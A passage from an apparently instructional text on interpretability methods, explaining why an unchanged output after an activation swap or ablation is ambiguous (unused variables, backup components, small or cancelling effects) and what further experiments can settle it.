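With c = 0.2 and γ = −0.5, the component contributes −0.3 in the intact model, 0.2 at the halfway point and 0.7 after a full swap. It already opposed the verdict in the intact model, and the intervention removed the signal it was opposing. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two values in between fairly well. A component that switched on at some threshold would produce a bend. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in this task, but Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output vectors favor or suppress words about truth, so it doesn't show that all self-repair works this way.

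### A variable that the network stores but does not use

A swap also leaves the output unchanged if no later computation uses the variable. Swaps along null-space directions are the clearest case, because researchers can verify from the weights that these directions don't affect the next computation. In other cases, the only evidence is that the output didn't change. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about where phrases end, BERT's accuracy barely changed, which could mean either that BERT doesn't use this information or that a backup compensates for its removal.

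A component's apparent meaning doesn't reliably show how it affects the output either. Many of the components that Ahmad and colleagues selected for their truth-related words had no effect on the verdict in the intact model, or opposed it. Yet most of them contributed differently once the main neurons changed, so a component that seems to have no effect may still respond to an intervention elsewhere.

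A variable can influence later computation without noticeably changing the final answer, so it helps to measure effects on intermediate activations too. Mueller studied a feature in Pythia-70M that helps the model continue sequences such as "1, 2, 3". A previously identified circuit, selected by effects on the model's output, contained nothing that explained how this feature arises. When Mueller measured effects on the feature itself, he found features earlier in the network for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. If changing a variable affects neither the answer nor any intermediate activation that could depend on it, the variable is more likely to be unused. Even then, the network may use it on other inputs, or only when it crosses a threshold such as zero.

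### An effect too small to change the answer

Removing the three Name Mover Heads left the correct name's logit well above the other name's on average, so IIA would miss most of the effect that the logit difference shows. Probabilities can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda note. Adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

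An average logit difference near zero can result from large effects in opposite directions that cancel out. Researchers should look at the spread across individual prompts before concluding that an effect is small.

### Why a null result is ambiguous

Suppose setting A to false leaves the output at "true". The table shows three possible explanations and a second experiment, in which B is false from the start.

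| What is true of the network | First experiment (A and B start true) | Second experiment (A starts true, B false) | A after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is A or B | true → true | true → false | false |
| The output is B, and A is unused | true → true | false → false | false |
| The output is A or B, but the intervention failed to change A | true → true | true → true | true |

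The first experiment gives the same result in all three cases, and more base runs with B true would not distinguish them. Gradients wouldn't either. In arithmetic, "A or B" is A + B − AB, and its derivative with respect to A is 1 − B, which is 0 when B is 1. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone. Only an experiment that also removes something else can distinguish them.

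### What a checked null result supports

An unchanged output is informative once separate evidence shows that A took its new value. High completeness on a validation probe is some evidence, but the probe may respond to directions that the network ignores. A case where the same intervention changes an answer is better evidence. In the toy network, copying the country changes the answer to the country question, so a failed swap can't explain the unchanged "no" about the capital of France.

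A faithful intervention that leaves the output unchanged can refute a hypothesis. If the output equals A in the high-level causal model, setting A to false should have made the output false, so the model is wrong for these inputs. The result also puts an upper bound on the average effect of changing A alone. Suppose the total effect is 5 logits and the intervention's effect is 0.02, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.07. Then changing A alone moves the output toward the source answer by at most about 1.4% of the total effect, on average over the prompts tested.

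The claim that the network does not use A needs more evidence than a null result from a single intervention. The effect should stay absent when researchers restore A, when they disable the likely backups, and when they freeze later components. These tests exclude only the alternatives they cover, so an unknown backup could still go undetected. McGrath and colleagues add that more important components are more likely to be robust to removal, so a single null result is a poor reason to call a component unimportant.
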